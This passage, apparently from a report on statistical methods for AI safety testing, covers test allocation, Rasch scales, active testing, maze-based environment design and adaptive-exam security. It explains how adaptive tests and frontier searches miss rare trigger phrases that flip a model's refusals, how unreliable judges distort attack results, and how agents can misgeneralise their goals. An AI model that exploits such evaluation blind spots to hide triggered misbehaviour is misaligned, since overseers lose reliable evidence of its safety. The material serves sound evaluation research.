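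Neyman's split assumes that all failures are equally harmful and that all tests cost the same. A frontier failure would have to be about 630 times as harmful as an easy one for the two groups to get equal numbers of tests. If costs differ, the formula divides each group's weight by the square root of its cost per test, so frontier tests that cost 100 times as much as easy ones would get a tenth of the weight they would get at equal cost.

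The assumption most likely to fail is that the mix of requests stays fixed. Attackers who learn which frontier requests work can send them repeatedly. If the 1,000 frontier requests became a million, about 61% of the tests should go to them.

### Choosing the split before knowing the failure rates

Neyman's formula requires the failure rates that the tests are supposed to measure. Testers usually estimate these rates with a small pilot, which can miss the same failures as a frontier search. There is a 99% chance that ten pilot tests on the easy requests would all pass. The estimated standard deviation would then be zero, and the formula would allocate no further tests to the easy requests, even though they cause 95% of the failures.

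Morikawa and colleagues simulated five groups with error rates from 2% to 35%. A rule that always followed its current estimates had a mean squared error 5 to 79 times that of the best split. On a real set of online comments, where a classifier's errors counted as failures, the same rule assigned 1,506 of 2,000 labels to the fifth of comments about which the classifier was least confident. The best split would have assigned 703 to them. An even split can be safer than a badly estimated one, a result that *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) credits to earlier work on small pilots.

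*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) uses a simple fix, adding half a pass and half a failure to each group's pilot results. Ten passes out of ten then count as a pass rate of about 95%, and the easy requests in the example keep more than 99.9% of the remaining tests. Morikawa and colleagues instead randomly draw a plausible variance for each group, so that a group with little data still gets chosen sometimes. Their method kept the mean squared error within about 15% of the best achievable in the simulation.

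They also warn that a split chosen for one overall average can neglect small groups that matter for safety, and they recommend a minimum number of tests for each group. For example, the 16 frontier tests above would leave a standard error of 12.5 percentage points on the frontier failure rate, which is too imprecise for anyone worried about attackers.

### Attacks that defeat every model

Suppose model A fails on 3 attacks and model B on 5. Adding ten attacks that defeat both raises the counts to 13 and 15 but leaves the ranking unchanged. Before choosing a fixed subset of a benchmark, Spagliardi and colleagues discard any item whose results have a variance of 0.01 or less across models. With the 29 to 82 models in their data, this removes only items on which every model had the same result, including any attack that works on every model.

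The Rasch model cannot place such an attack on its scale either. If no model ever passes, a difficulty of 10 fits the data better than 5, and 20 fits better still. In Wang and colleagues' data, the standard error of item difficulty is normally between 0.15 and 1 logit, but it rose to about a million logits when they kept items that each model either always passed or always failed.

Removing these items is good practice for building a scale. For safety, though, an attack that defeats every model may be the most important finding, because an attacker can use it without knowing which model a product runs on, and switching models doesn't help the developer. A failure-rate estimate still counts such attacks, while an ability estimate leaves them out. For example, a group of 1,000 requests on which the model always fails has a standard deviation of zero, so Neyman's formula assigns it few tests,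 but the group still adds 1,000 failures to the estimated total.

The item is also uninformative only for the models tested so far. Once a model resists the attack, the item distinguishes that model from the others, but a tester who has deleted the item will not see the difference.

### A trigger does not fit on the scale

Under the Rasch model, the gap between a model's log-odds of passing two items equals the difference between the items' difficulties, so it must be the same for every model. Suppose a harmful request has two versions, one plain and one with a particular phrase added. Most models treat the versions alike, so their gap is zero, but one model refuses the plain version 99.9% of the time and the version with the phrase only 1% of the time. Its gap is 11.5 logits, and no pair of difficulties can fit both it and the others. If the reference group contains only ordinary models,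 both versions get the same difficulty, and the formula predicts that the unusual model will refuse both 99.9% of the time.

As ordinary items accumulate, the ability estimate settles on the model's ordinary behaviour and its standard error shrinks towards zero. The tester becomes more confident without learning anything about the trigger phrase. If the phrase appears in one item in 10,000, a test of 50 random items has a 0.5% chance of including it. Even if the test did include it, the single failure would lower the overall score only slightly, as if the model were a little less safe on everything.

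Statistical models with several abilities can represent weaknesses that many AI models share. Spagliardi and colleagues give the example of an AI model that resists direct harmful requests but not prompt injection. How many abilities safety data require is an empirical question. However, extra abilities would not help with a trigger that only the target has, because other models' responses contain no trace of it.

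### Erratic judging imitates the frontier

Suppose that 3% of candidate items are true frontier items, and that another 2% look like frontier items because the judge effectively passes or fails the target's replies at random, with equal probability. If a search keeps both kinds equally often, 40% of the items it keeps will be artefacts. If only 1% of candidates were true frontier items, the share would be two-thirds. Running each item more often does not help, because a random judge produces a pass rate of about 50% whether the item is run 40 times or 4,000.

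The 2% is hypothetical, but inconsistent verdicts are common. *Same Attack, Different Judge* (2026) reports that language-model judges changed 4.0% to 8.6% of their verdicts when given the same case again. The effect on a frontier search depends on how those changes are distributed. A 4% rate of change could mean that the judge gives random 50/50 verdicts on 8% of cases and is consistent on the rest, which would produce many artefacts in the search. It could also mean that the judge has a 2% chance of random error on every case. An item the target always passes would then show a pass rate of 98%, and the search would correctly discard it.

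Testers can find these artefacts by judging the same reply several times. The variation comes from the judge if the verdict on a fixed text keeps changing, and from the target if each reply gets a steady verdict but different replies get different ones. *The Great Pretender* (2026) takes this approach to attacks on language models, studying the randomness of both the judges and the generated text.

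A search for the strongest attacks introduces a different error, because it favours attacks whose replies the judge consistently mistakes for failures. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that judges of adversarial tests did only slightly better than chance on average. It also found that Best-of-N, an attack that tries many variations of a prompt until one succeeds, benefited disproportionately from false alarms.

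*Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (Berrada, Kossen and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar problem with human labels. Their method favours items on which it predicts the target will do badly, and it performed poorly for one model on a set of sentences from film reviews. They examined the 45 sentences whose labels the target rated least likely and judged 75% of those labels to be wrong. After they removed these and other suspicious sentences, the method worked again.

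### Weighting the results

Testers can choose items unevenly and still estimate the overall failure rate without bias. Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Active Testing*, do this with importance weighting. They pick items at random but give some a higher chance than others, then count each result roughly in inverse proportion to that chance. If an easy request is a hundredth as likely to be picked as a frontier request, its result counts about 100 times as much. Their exact weight for the mth test is:

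weight = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × (1/((N − m + 1) × q) − 1)

Here N is the number of items in the pool, M is the total number of tests, and q is the probability of picking the item tested at step m. If every remaining item is equally likely, q is 1/(N − m + 1) and the weight is 1. Without the weights, a tester who favours items on which the model is uncertain will overestimate the model's error rate.

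On image-recognition tasks, Kossen and colleagues needed only a quarter to a half as many labels as random testing to reach the same precision. On text-classification tasks, Berrada and colleagues typically reduced the estimation error for language models by 25% to 50%. Neither gain came from aiming at the frontier. Ideally, Kossen and colleagues would pick each item in proportion to its expected loss. If each failure counts as a loss of one, this rule would put about 95% of the tests in the example on easy requests.

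Weighting removes bias but not noise. If only 100 of the 10,000 tests go to easy requests, the weighted estimate is right on average, but its standard error is 31,600, as shown in the table above. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, had this problem when they applied the weights to written answers. They used a smaller model to predict which questions the target would be uncertain about. Where the predictions were wrong, a few results with huge weights dominated the estimate, and the method did no better than random testing. They then grouped questions by estimated uncertainty instead, with at least one test in each group, and saved 22.9% of the labelling budget on average.

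Kossen and colleagues limit the weights by giving every item at least 0.2 times its chance under random selection. In the example, this would guarantee about 2,000 easy tests and reduce the standard error of total failures to about 7,100.

Reserving a share of the tests for random requests outside the frontier is simpler and makes the estimate of ability only slightly less precise. Moving 3,000 of the 10,000 tests from the frontier to easy requests raises the standard error of ability from 0.020 to 0.024. If all 3,000 pass, the rule of three gives an upper limit on the failure rate of 3/3,000, or 0.1%, with 95% confidence, because a model with a failure rate of 0.1% would pass 3,000 tests in a row only about 5% of the time.

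A limit of 0.1% still allows 10,000 failures in ten million requests. Lowering the limit to ten failures would take about 3 million clean tests, so some researchers try to forecast rare failures instead of waiting to observe them. The rule also assumes that the tests are independent random draws from the requests people send, and that the judge catches every failure. If the judge misses half, the limit doubles to 0.2%. The limit applies to the average failure rate, which could stay below 0.1% even if a phrase that appears in one request in 100,000 made the model fail every time.

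### Requests that can never be selected

Weighting cannot help with a request that has no chance of being selected, because the tester will never have a result to weight and calculating the weight would require dividing by zero. Kossen and colleagues' guarantee against bias therefore holds only if every remaining item in the pool could be picked. The standard adaptive test violates this condition at every step because it always takes the most informative item. Picking at random, with higher odds for more informative items, restores the guarantee but makes the test somewhat less efficient.

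Even then, the guarantee covers only tests in the pool. Dynamic Boundary Evaluation combines at most three skills, so no weighting of its results can account for an attack that needs four. A language model that writes tests freely can in principle produce almost any text, but a phrase it has a one-in-a-trillion chance of writing will almost certainly never appear. If it did, its enormous weight would make the estimate useless.

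Suppose two models behave identically on every request that a procedure can select. On all other requests, one is always safe and the other always fails. The procedure would produce the same results for both, except for chance variation, so no calculation based on those results could distinguish them. To detect the difference, a tester would have to change which requests the procedure can select.

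## Experiments with automatically generated training environments

Reinforcement learning researchers faced the problem of selecting tests before red teamers did. Their agents learn by trial and error in simulated environments such as mazes, and an agent trained on one kind of maze often fails in another. Some researchers therefore use a second program to design the environments, called levels, during training. This approach is called unsupervised environment design. A level corresponds to a test item in red teaming, and the second program corresponds to the generator. Because a computer can check whether a small maze has a solution, researchers can determine fairly precisely what a rule for choosing difficulty misses.

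### Adversaries that build mazes

An obvious way to generate training environments is to reward an adversary for lowering the agent's score. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) tried this in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, using mazes in which the adversary places the agent, the goal and then the walls. The adversary can guarantee itself the highest possible reward by walling off the goal, but the agent then learns nothing because no agent could reach it.

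Their alternative, PAIRED, adds a second agent on the adversary's side. Both agents try each level several times, and the adversary's reward is the second agent's best score minus the first agent's average score. This difference estimates regret, the gap between the best achievable score and the score the first agent gets. If the goal is unreachable, both agents score zero and so does the adversary. The adversary gets a high reward only if it builds a level that the second agent can solve and the first can't. Faster solutions also score higher, so the reward is highest for the easiest level that the first agent still fails. Once the first agent learns to solve that level, the adversary has to build a harder one.

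Dennis and colleagues then tested the agents on hand-designed mazes they had never seen. In a labyrinth, agents trained with PAIRED reached the goal in 40% of trials, compared with 10% for agents trained against the score-lowering adversary and none for agents trained on random mazes. In a harder maze, the figures were 18%, 0% and 0%. Each figure comes from only 50 trials over five training runs, so 18% means nine successes.

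With pass-or-fail scoring, the regret on a solvable level is the agent's failure rate, 1 − p. It is largest where the agent always fails, so an adversary that maximises regret does not aim at the competence frontier. Dennis and colleagues also proved that if success always scores well above failure, and a single agent could succeed on every solvable level, then any agent that minimises its worst-case regret will do so too. This guarantee does not apply if two levels look the same to the agent but require different actions.

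### Stuck on two T-mazes

Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024), in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, studied irreducible regret with a pair of T-mazes. The goal is on the left in one maze and on the right in the other, and the agent can't see which maze it is in. It scores +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for failing. An agent that goes each way half the time scores 0 on average, while one that knew where the goal was would score 1, so the regret, which is the difference between these scores, is 1.0 in both mazes. Going left more often lowers the regret in one maze but raises it in the other. The regret is irreducible because no strategy can bring it below 1.0 in both mazes.

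The adversary can also choose ordinary mazes, where the agent scores 0.9 for reaching the goal and 0 for failing, so its regret is at most 0.9. An adversary that maximises regret will therefore settle on the two T-mazes, showing each half the time, and stop showing ordinary mazes. The agent has nothing left to learn from the T-mazes and gets no practice on ordinary mazes. Minimising the worst regret doesn't help, because it is 1.0 whether the agent solves every ordinary maze or none. Beukman and colleagues call this problem regret stagnation.

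Their refined objective, Bayesian level-perfect minimax regret, breaks the tie in stages:

1. The agent and adversary play the usual game until it settles, here on the T-mazes.
2. The agent's behaviour is now fixed in every situation that could arise in the levels the adversary chose.
3. The adversary must choose from the remaining levels, and the agent learns to minimise its worst regret there, changing its behaviour only in situations that are still open.
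4. The process repeats until an adversary has covered every level.

The agent keeps its original guarantee, because its behaviour on the T-mazes never changes, and its worst regret on the remaining levels can only fall or stay the same. The drawback is that when an ordinary maze starts out looking like a T-maze, the agent must follow the same fixed behaviour until the two look different.

Beukman and colleagues built the ReMiDi algorithm for this objective. It approximates these stages with a series of level collections, and rejects a new level if everything the agent would experience there could also have happened in an earlier collection. The algorithm must compute which experiences each level can produce, which is easy in a toy maze but much harder elsewhere.

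The experiment compared ReMiDi with Prioritized Level Replay (PLR), which generates random levels and keeps the highest-regret ones for training. PLR was given exact regret values, so errors in estimating regret could not explain the result. PLR ended up training almost entirely on T-mazes and did worse than ReMiDi on ordinary test mazes.

A second game shows the failure more clearly. The agent must pull the one correct lever out of 64, and the adversary decides whether the agent can see which one is correct. A correct pull scores +1 and a wrong one −1, and both scores are multiplied by ten if the answer is hidden. Guessing a hidden answer therefore has a regret of about 19.7, while even the worst play on a visible answer has a regret of only 2. Both methods learned to guess when the answer was hidden and were right about one time in 64. ReMiDi also learned to pull the correct lever whenever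 it was visible. PLR had hardly ever trained with the answer visible and failed at this easier task.

Experiments with simulated walking robots gave similar results. The adversary could choose between walking and an unguessable task with large rewards and penalties. For a four-legged robot, PLR finished with an average walking score of −50, compared with 257 for ReMiDi. For a running robot, the scores were −19 and 321.

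Beukman and colleagues designed all these settings to contain irreducible regret. They acknowledge that stagnation had not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks, partly because earlier methods did not measure regret accurately enough to get stuck on it.

### Success rates in place of regret

Calculating exact regret requires knowing the best possible play on every level, so most methods use a substitute. One common score is the agent's highest return so far on a level minus its current predicted return. Another averages the amounts by which the agent did better than predicted. *No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) tested both scores on 2,500 levels of a robot-navigation task, spread evenly from levels the agent never solved to levels it always solved. The first score rose slightly with the success rate, although regret should fall as success rises. The second was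 so noisy that it gave high scores to many levels the agent had already mastered.

The agent's average success rate was between 84% and 97% on the levels that PLR and a related method, ACCEL, kept for practice. These methods were meant to find the agent's largest shortcomings, but they spent most of their time on levels it could already solve. A red-teaming search could fail in the same way if it optimises a predicted score without running the target.

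Rutherford and colleagues proposed measuring success directly. Their method, Sampling for Learnability, runs the agent on thousands of random levels, estimates its success rate p on each, and trains on the levels with the highest p(1 − p). They justify the formula by treating p as the chance of a successful attempt to learn from and 1 − p as the room for improvement. The levels it selected had an average success rate of 59%.

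This learnability score is exactly the Fisher information of one response in the Rasch model. Researchers training agents wanted the levels that would teach the most, and test designers wanted the items that would reveal the most about a test-taker. Both arrived at the variance of a pass-or-fail result. The score is still used to choose levels, for example in *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026). Other researchers have kept regret and tried to estimate it better, as in *TRACED* (2025).

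The two scores differ most where the agent always fails:

| Level | Success rate, p | Regret | Learnability, p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mastered | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| At the frontier | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Solvable but never solved | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Learnability scores a solvable level that the agent never solves the same as an impossible one. In a maze, this is often an acceptable drawback, because learnability doesn't require knowing which levels have a solution. Rutherford and colleagues also tried a version of regret that used only levels known to be solvable. It did about as well as learnability on the navigation task, but poorly when impossible levels could be included.

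The exact target success rate mattered less than avoiding the extremes. In tests that moved the score's peak away from 50%, a peak at 60% worked best and a peak at 99% did badly. Giving the same score to all levels with success rates strictly between 0% and 100% worked less well than p(1 − p), but still beat the older methods.

They also changed how they evaluated the agents. Average success hardly distinguished the training methods on the navigation task, because every agent could solve most levels. They therefore ran each agent ten times on each of 10,000 random solvable levels, then ran it again on the levels where it had done worst and counted only the second set of runs. If the first set had counted, an agent with a 90% chance of success on every level would have appeared to succeed only about 58% of the time on its worst 1% of levels, because those would be the levels where it had been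 unlucky. Agents trained by learnability did clearly better on their worst levels, both in this task and in the standard maze benchmark.

This evaluation is better suited to finding failures than frontier sampling because it starts from a random sample and keeps the levels where the agent always fails. But ten runs per level are too few to reveal rare failures.

Rutherford and colleagues also repeated the evaluation on easier levels, with at most half the usual number of obstacles. Agents trained on levels selected for learnability kept their advantage in robot navigation and performed about as well as the others in the mazes. In these tests, training at the frontier did not produce agents that were unusually weak on easy levels.

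### Locked doors and misplaced cheese

Sampling by learnability, p(1 − p), did less well when only a few levels required an extra skill. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, added a key and a locked door to the mazes. The agent can walk around the door in most random mazes, but in a small share the door blocks the only route and the agent needs the key. The researchers tested agents on these mazes. Learnability sampling performed poorly, and PLR with the older regret scores performed very poorly.

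Mead and colleagues replaced these scores with one based on the whole attempt. It is high when the agent reaches a position it estimates to be promising and then does worse than that position allowed. PLR with this score was the best of the existing methods. The new score is also zero for any level the agent has never solved, so discarding such levels can't by itself explain why learnability did worse. They suggest that the final outcome provides too little information because it does not show where in the maze the agent went wrong.

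They also built a generator that draws each part of the maze only as it comes into the agent's view, which makes it easier to learn which design choices caused trouble. Its advantage grew in larger mazes, where random sampling rarely produces a door that matters, but training took about four times as long. Red teamers could face the same problem when an attack works only if several unusual features occur together, because random combinations will seldom include all of them.

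A skilled agent can still fail by pursuing the wrong goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) describes a mouse that learns to find cheese in mazes where the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner. The mouse may learn to go to the corner instead of to the cheese. If the cheese is elsewhere in one training maze out of 1,000, going to the corner loses at most 0.1% of the achievable score, too little for ordinary training to correct reliably. A mouse that has learned this will navigate competently to the corner even when the cheese is elsewhere.

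This failure is unrelated to difficulty, because the mouse could easily have reached the cheese. Regret exposes it, since an agent that ignores the cheese loses the whole reward whenever the cheese is elsewhere. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that an agent whose worst regret is close to the minimum can't have this fault to any serious degree, while an agent with a nearly optimal average score can. In experiments, training with existing regret-based methods was more robust than training on random levels, but did not always prevent the fault.

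The experiments did not include learnability sampling. Its formula would give a score of zero to the mazes that expose a mouse that always goes to the corner, because that mouse has a p of 0 on them. If the mouse still explored a little, it would sometimes find the cheese by chance, and those mazes would get a positive score. The proof also assumes that the adversary can produce the revealing mazes and that the reward is correct in them. The equivalent in red teaming would be a generator that can write the trigger phrase and a judge that recognises the resulting failure.

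### Ice that the driver cannot see

Choosing levels by any of these scores changes how often the agent meets each situation. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2022) call this curriculum-induced covariate shift in *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design*, and work out when it does harm. The mix of levels matters when something important is hidden from the agent, because the best action then depends on how common each possibility is. If the agent can see everything that matters, training on an unusual mix does not change the best action in any level.

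In the first experiment by Jiang and colleagues, the agent crosses up to eight rooms and then eats either an apple or a banana. The apple is correct 70% of the time and earns 3, while the banana is correct 30% of the time and earns 10. The agent should always choose the banana, which earns 3.0 on average, compared with 2.1 for the apple. But an adversary that controls which fruit is correct can keep making the fruit the agent currently chooses the wrong one. The curriculum switched back and forth between the fruits, and the agent did worse than one trained on random levels. The problem went away when the researchers set the correct fruit at random and let the curriculum control only the rooms.

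With that simple fix, the curriculum can no longer control rare dangers. In their second experiment, a car drives on tracks where invisible black ice covers an average of 6% of the surface. Their method, SAMPLR, lets the curriculum choose unusually icy tracks but calculates what the agent learns from each step as if the ice occurred at its real frequency, given what the agent has seen so far. This correction serves the same purpose as the importance weights that Kossen and colleagues use in testing.

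| Training method | Score with realistic ice | Score with 40% ice |
|---|---|---|
| Random tracks | 581 ± 23 | 95 ± 41 |
| Uncorrected curriculum | 543 ± 21 | 43 ± 38 |
| Curriculum with ice left to chance | 618 ± 6 | 75 ± 39 |
| SAMPLR | 616 ± 6 | 195 ± 11 |

The uncorrected curriculum came last in both columns, although its gap to random tracks is within the noise. Searching for regret produced too little ice in training, where one might expect too much, probably because ice-free tracks allow higher scores and so leave more room for regret. It is therefore risky to guess from a search rule which situations will be too rare in training.

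SAMPLR's guarantee holds only if the curriculum can still produce every level that occurs in reality. Beukman and colleagues point out that stagnation breaks this requirement, because an adversary that shows only T-mazes gives all other levels zero probability.

### From mazes to requests

A nurse and an abuser might both ask, in the same words, which dose of a sedative is dangerous for an elderly patient. Answering helps both of them, and refusing stops the abuser but fails the nurse. Like the agent in the T-maze, the target can't tell which case it is in, because it sees only the words.

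Suppose half the askers are nurses and half are abusers, the judge knows who is asking, and the tester records all of them under one item. A target that answers 80% of the time passes with 80% of the nurses and 20% of the abusers, so its overall pass rate is 50%. The pass rate is also 50% if the target always answers or always refuses. A frontier search would therefore give this item its highest reward however often the target answered. The learnability score has the same weakness in the original T-mazes, where an agent that guesses evenly has a p of 0.5 and so gets the maximum score of 0.25.

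Current systems mostly avoid this because their judges assess only the text. Dynamic Boundary Evaluation, for example, labels each request as harmful or harmless in advance, which puts the ambiguity in the label. A target that always answers the sedative question has a p of 0 if the question is labelled harmful and 1 if it is labelled harmless.

The best response also depends on who usually asks, as in the fruit experiment. Suppose answering an abuser does 50 times as much harm as refusing a nurse. If 99% of askers are nurses, always answering causes 0.5 units of harm per request and always refusing causes 0.99, so the target should answer. If half are abusers, answering causes 25 units and refusing causes 0.5, so it should refuse. A test set with an unrealistic mix could therefore give the better policy a lower score. Context such as a developer's instruction that the users are hospital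 staff lets the target tell the two cases apart.

The analogy is weaker in other respects, mainly because a fixed model under test does not learn from its items. Stagnation keeps a learning agent from acquiring skills, but with a fixed target it only wastes the tester's runs and leaves other requests untested. The remedy is also simpler, because the tester can set the ambiguous item aside without having to protect anything the target has learned. If developers train an attacking model and the target together, the target does learn, and stagnation could again keep it from acquiring skills.

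The encouraging result on easy levels does not carry over to red teaming either. Agents that practised at the frontier could apply what they learned to easier levels, but testing a fixed model at the frontier does not correct its failures on easier cases.

Regret also suits refusal tests better than mazes, because a maze may have no solution, whereas a model can always refuse a clearly harmful request. The target's regret is therefore its failure rate, which a tester can estimate without a second agent or an optimal player. The main reason for dropping maze levels with a p of 0 is that they may be impossible, and this does not apply to attacks that make clearly harmful requests. A search for the highest regret would keep an attack with a p of 0, but, like a frontier search, it would pass over rare failures on easy requests.

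### One fall in 110,000 attempts

*Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, an earlier study by Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), examined a fixed agent that very rarely failed, a simulated humanoid trained to stand without falling. After about 300,000 training episodes, a typical agent fell once in 110,000 attempts. Random testing for the same number of episodes would have had about a 6% chance of finding no falls.

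A program can't learn what causes falls from so few examples. Uesato and colleagues therefore used records from earlier in training, when the agent was weaker and fell more often. They trained a neural network to predict how likely the agent was to fall, given its starting posture and the stage of training. To search for a failure, they drew many random postures, ran the finished agent from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until it fell.

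| | Random testing | With the failure predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid, median attempts to find a fall | 110,000 | 33 |
| Simulated car, median attempts to find a crash | 1,000 | 5 |

For the humanoid, the expected search time fell from 77 hours to 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor. The predictor can badly misjudge the overall failure rate and still work, because the search depends only on which starts the predictor ranks as most dangerous. Replaying the starts that had caused falls during training was also faster than random testing in most cases. But replaying found no failures for one of the five humanoid agents, because that agent had learned to handle all the starts that had once made it fall, though it still failed from others.

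Estimating the failure rate requires choosing tests differently. The least noisy estimate comes from picking each start in proportion to its natural frequency times the square root of its failure probability, then weighting the results to remove the bias. For rare failures, this nearly matches Neyman's formula, but it still samples starts where failure is certain. Uesato and colleagues needed 15,000 attempts to get within a factor of three of the humanoid's true failure rate with 95% confidence, compared with 510,000 for random testing.

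They also compared 50 versions of the humanoid agent saved during training. Random testing found no failures in 36 of them, so it could not rank those 36. The predictor helped them pick an agent more than three times as reliable as the one random testing would have chosen.

This method depends on weaker agents failing in ways related to the finished agent's failures. For a language model, the weaker agents could be earlier versions from its own training, and a predictor trained on their failures might identify requests that the final model still occasionally gets wrong. The predictor would have few relevant examples if a fault appeared only in the last stage of training, such as a response to a trigger phrase that earlier versions ignored. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that the method is not enough when the failures are unrelated. As a safeguard, they suggest also running random tests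 and using the estimate from those tests if they find several failures, which at worst doubles the amount of testing.

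## What decades of adaptive testing of people have shown

In the 1990s, examining boards began using computerised adaptive tests on a large scale to aim questions at the edge of each person's ability. Wainer (2000), in *CATs*, counted more than a million such tests in 1999 across four large American programmes, including the Graduate Record Examination (GRE). Wainer worked at the Educational Testing Service, which ran the GRE, and wrote that adaptive testing, "like Marxism and Christianity, seems to work better in theory than in practice". Most of the trouble came from factors that the tests' formulas leave out, and people who test AI models face much of the same trouble, sometimes in a worse form.

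### The same few questions

A test that always picks the most informative item keeps choosing the same ones. Information grows with the square of discrimination, so a few sharply discriminating items are nearly always the most informative at ability levels close to their difficulty. Wainer reports that 15% to 20% of a pool commonly supplies more than half of the items that people see. Barrada, Mazuela and Olea, in *Maximum information stratification method for controlling item exposure in computerized adaptive testing*, point out that money spent on items nobody sees is wasted, and that test-takers may share the frequently used items with others.

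The second drawback grows quickly. Suppose two people each take a 20-item test drawn from a pool of 500 items. If the program uses the pool evenly, each of the first person's items has a 20/500 chance of appearing in the second person's test, so the tests share 4% of their items on average. If the program uses only 100 of the 500, they share 20/100, or 20%. Suppose 20 people then each remember half of their items and combine their notes. The next person to take the test would recognise about 33% of the items in the first case and 88% in the second.

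Writing more items helps less than expected, because the program overuses the best of the new ones too. In *Rescuing Computerized Testing by Breaking Zipf's Law* (2000), Wainer found that with the exposure controls of the time, a pool had to grow exponentially for its security to grow linearly. If doubling a pool from 500 to 1,000 items raises security by one step, the next step takes 1,000 more items and the one after that takes 2,000 more.

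### What 22 test-takers could remember

Collecting an adaptive test's questions can take little effort. According to Motz, the federal judge who later heard the case, 22 employees of Kaplan, a test-preparation company, took the computerised GRE in the second half of 1994 and proved that its questions recurred often enough for people to memorise them and pass them on. Kaplan did not assign the employees particular parts of the test to memorise. The Los Angeles Times' *Electronic Grad School Test Challenged* (1994), which put the number of employees at 20, reported that they had collected 70% to 80% of the questions after taking the test once each.

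Kaplan took the questions to ETS without publishing them. ETS suspended the test for the last week of December and promised to show each question to a smaller share of students. Its president, Nancy Cole, said there was no evidence that anyone's results had been compromised, and pointed out that coaching companies had commercial reasons to dislike computerised tests. ETS also sued Kaplan. *ETS Settles Lawsuit Against Kaplan Over Alleged Misuse of Test Questions* (Viadero, 1998) reported that Kaplan paid $150,000 and agreed not to memorise ETS questions again.

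Court documents made ETS look less well prepared. *ETS and Test Cheating*, by FairTest, a group that campaigns against the misuse of standardised tests, draws on depositions from the case. ETS had used a single pool of questions from November 1993 to September 1994 and a second one for the next three months. A year before the launch, two of its test developers had warned that a group might memorise parts of the pool and combine them. Cole conceded in a deposition that one or two good memorisers could have given a later test-taker a substantial advantage.

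Answering questions does not change a language model's weights, so the model itself keeps no record of a test. But if it runs on the developer's servers, the developer receives every item in full and can keep them all in logs. In the example above, the logs of 20 tests would hold 56% of an evenly used pool, or 99% of the 100 items that a greedy program uses. This does no harm unless a model is trained on those items or close copies of them.

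Spagliardi and colleagues begin each test with an ability estimate of zero, so greedy selection gives every model the same first item from a given bank. Each pass or fail then determines the next item, which allows at most two possible second items, four third items and eight fourth items. The first four items of every test therefore come from a set of at most 15, however large the bank.

### Rationing the best items

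The simplest remedies make item selection partly random. *A Review of Item Exposure Control Strategies for Computerized Adaptive Testing* (Georgiadou, Triantafillou and Economides, 2007) describes a 1983 method that picks the first item at random from the five most informative, the second from the four most informative, and so on. From the fifth item onwards, it picks the most informative item available.

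The Sympson-Hetter method, from 1985, instead puts a ceiling on how often each item appears:

P(item appears) = P(program selects it) × P(program uses it once selected)

Suppose an item is the most informative choice for 60% of test-takers and the ceiling on its use is 20%. Each time the program selects the item, it has a one-in-three chance of being given. Otherwise the program blocks it for that person and moves to the next best item. Holding one item back means its substitutes are selected more often, so designers find the right probabilities by simulating the whole test repeatedly. They must repeat the simulations if the pool or the population changes much.

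Blocking an item makes the test less precise. If the blocked item has a discrimination of 2 and its substitute 1.5, they provide 1.0 and 0.56 units of information at the frontier. Using the better item a third of the time gives an average of 0.71 units, 29% less than always using it at that point in the test.

A ceiling on an item's overall use can still allow heavy use at one level of ability. An item that appears in 20% of all tests may appear in every test taken by the most able fifth of test-takers. Later versions therefore set a ceiling for each level. In one comparison that Georgiadou and colleagues review, one such version controlled exposure best out of five methods but lost some precision, mainly for the weakest and strongest test-takers. This is a problem for testing AI, where a new model often falls outside the ability range of the models used to calibrate the item bank, and few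 items suit it even before ceilings restrict the choice.

Chang and Ying (1999), in *a-stratified multistage computerized adaptive testing*, sort the item pool into layers by discrimination and start the test with the least discriminating layer. A highly discriminating item is informative only close to its own difficulty, so using one early, when the ability estimate is rough, often wastes it. The test moves to the more discriminating layers once the ability estimate is more precise. This makes item exposure more even and reduces the number of items that test-takers share, but the test is somewhat less efficient. Gu, Ling and Qu (2019), in *A Modified a-Stratified Method for Computerized Adaptive Testing*, attribute the lost efficiency to too little use of the most discriminating items in the later stages, and describe a variant that recovers precision by taking more items from the more discriminating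 layers.

A side effect of stratification is that every test includes some items of low discrimination, which a program that maximises information hardly ever runs. Passing such an item has little to do with overall ability. This side effect matters more in safety testing than in exams. Low discrimination often means that an exam question is badly written, but in a safety test it can also mean that the item exposes a weakness shared by strong and weak models.

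### Questions that change difficulty

When people share test questions, those questions become easier, and a test that still uses the old difficulties will overestimate ability. Difficulty can also change without cheating. *Item Pool Maintenance in the Presence of Item Parameter Drift* (Bock, Muraki and Pfeiffenberger, 1988) examined ten years of results from the College Board's physics test. It found that the items' difficulties had drifted steadily relative to one another, but found no such drift in their discrimination. The direction of an item's drift depended on its content and reflected changes in what American secondary schools emphasised.

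The results show only relative drift because the Rasch formula depends just on the gap between ability and difficulty. If every student improved by half a logit, the data would look exactly as if every item had become half a logit easier. The British statistician Harvey Goldstein emphasized this problem in 1983. *Measuring educational standards*, a later essay, argues that there is no purely objective statistical way to measure changes in standards, because somebody has to decide what has stayed the same.

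In practice, testers assume that certain items, called anchors, have not changed in difficulty. They hold the anchors at their old difficulties, place all other items relative to them, and check each anchor against a fresh estimate from new data. They recalibrate or drop any anchor that has moved too far. *Investigating Drift Displacement in Rasch Item Calibrations* explains that this check can mislead because a widely used program centres the fresh estimates on zero. Suppose four of ten anchors become one logit easier and the other six do not change. The average difficulty falls by 0.4 logits, so after centring, the four seem only 0.6 logits easier and the other six seem 0.4 logits harder.

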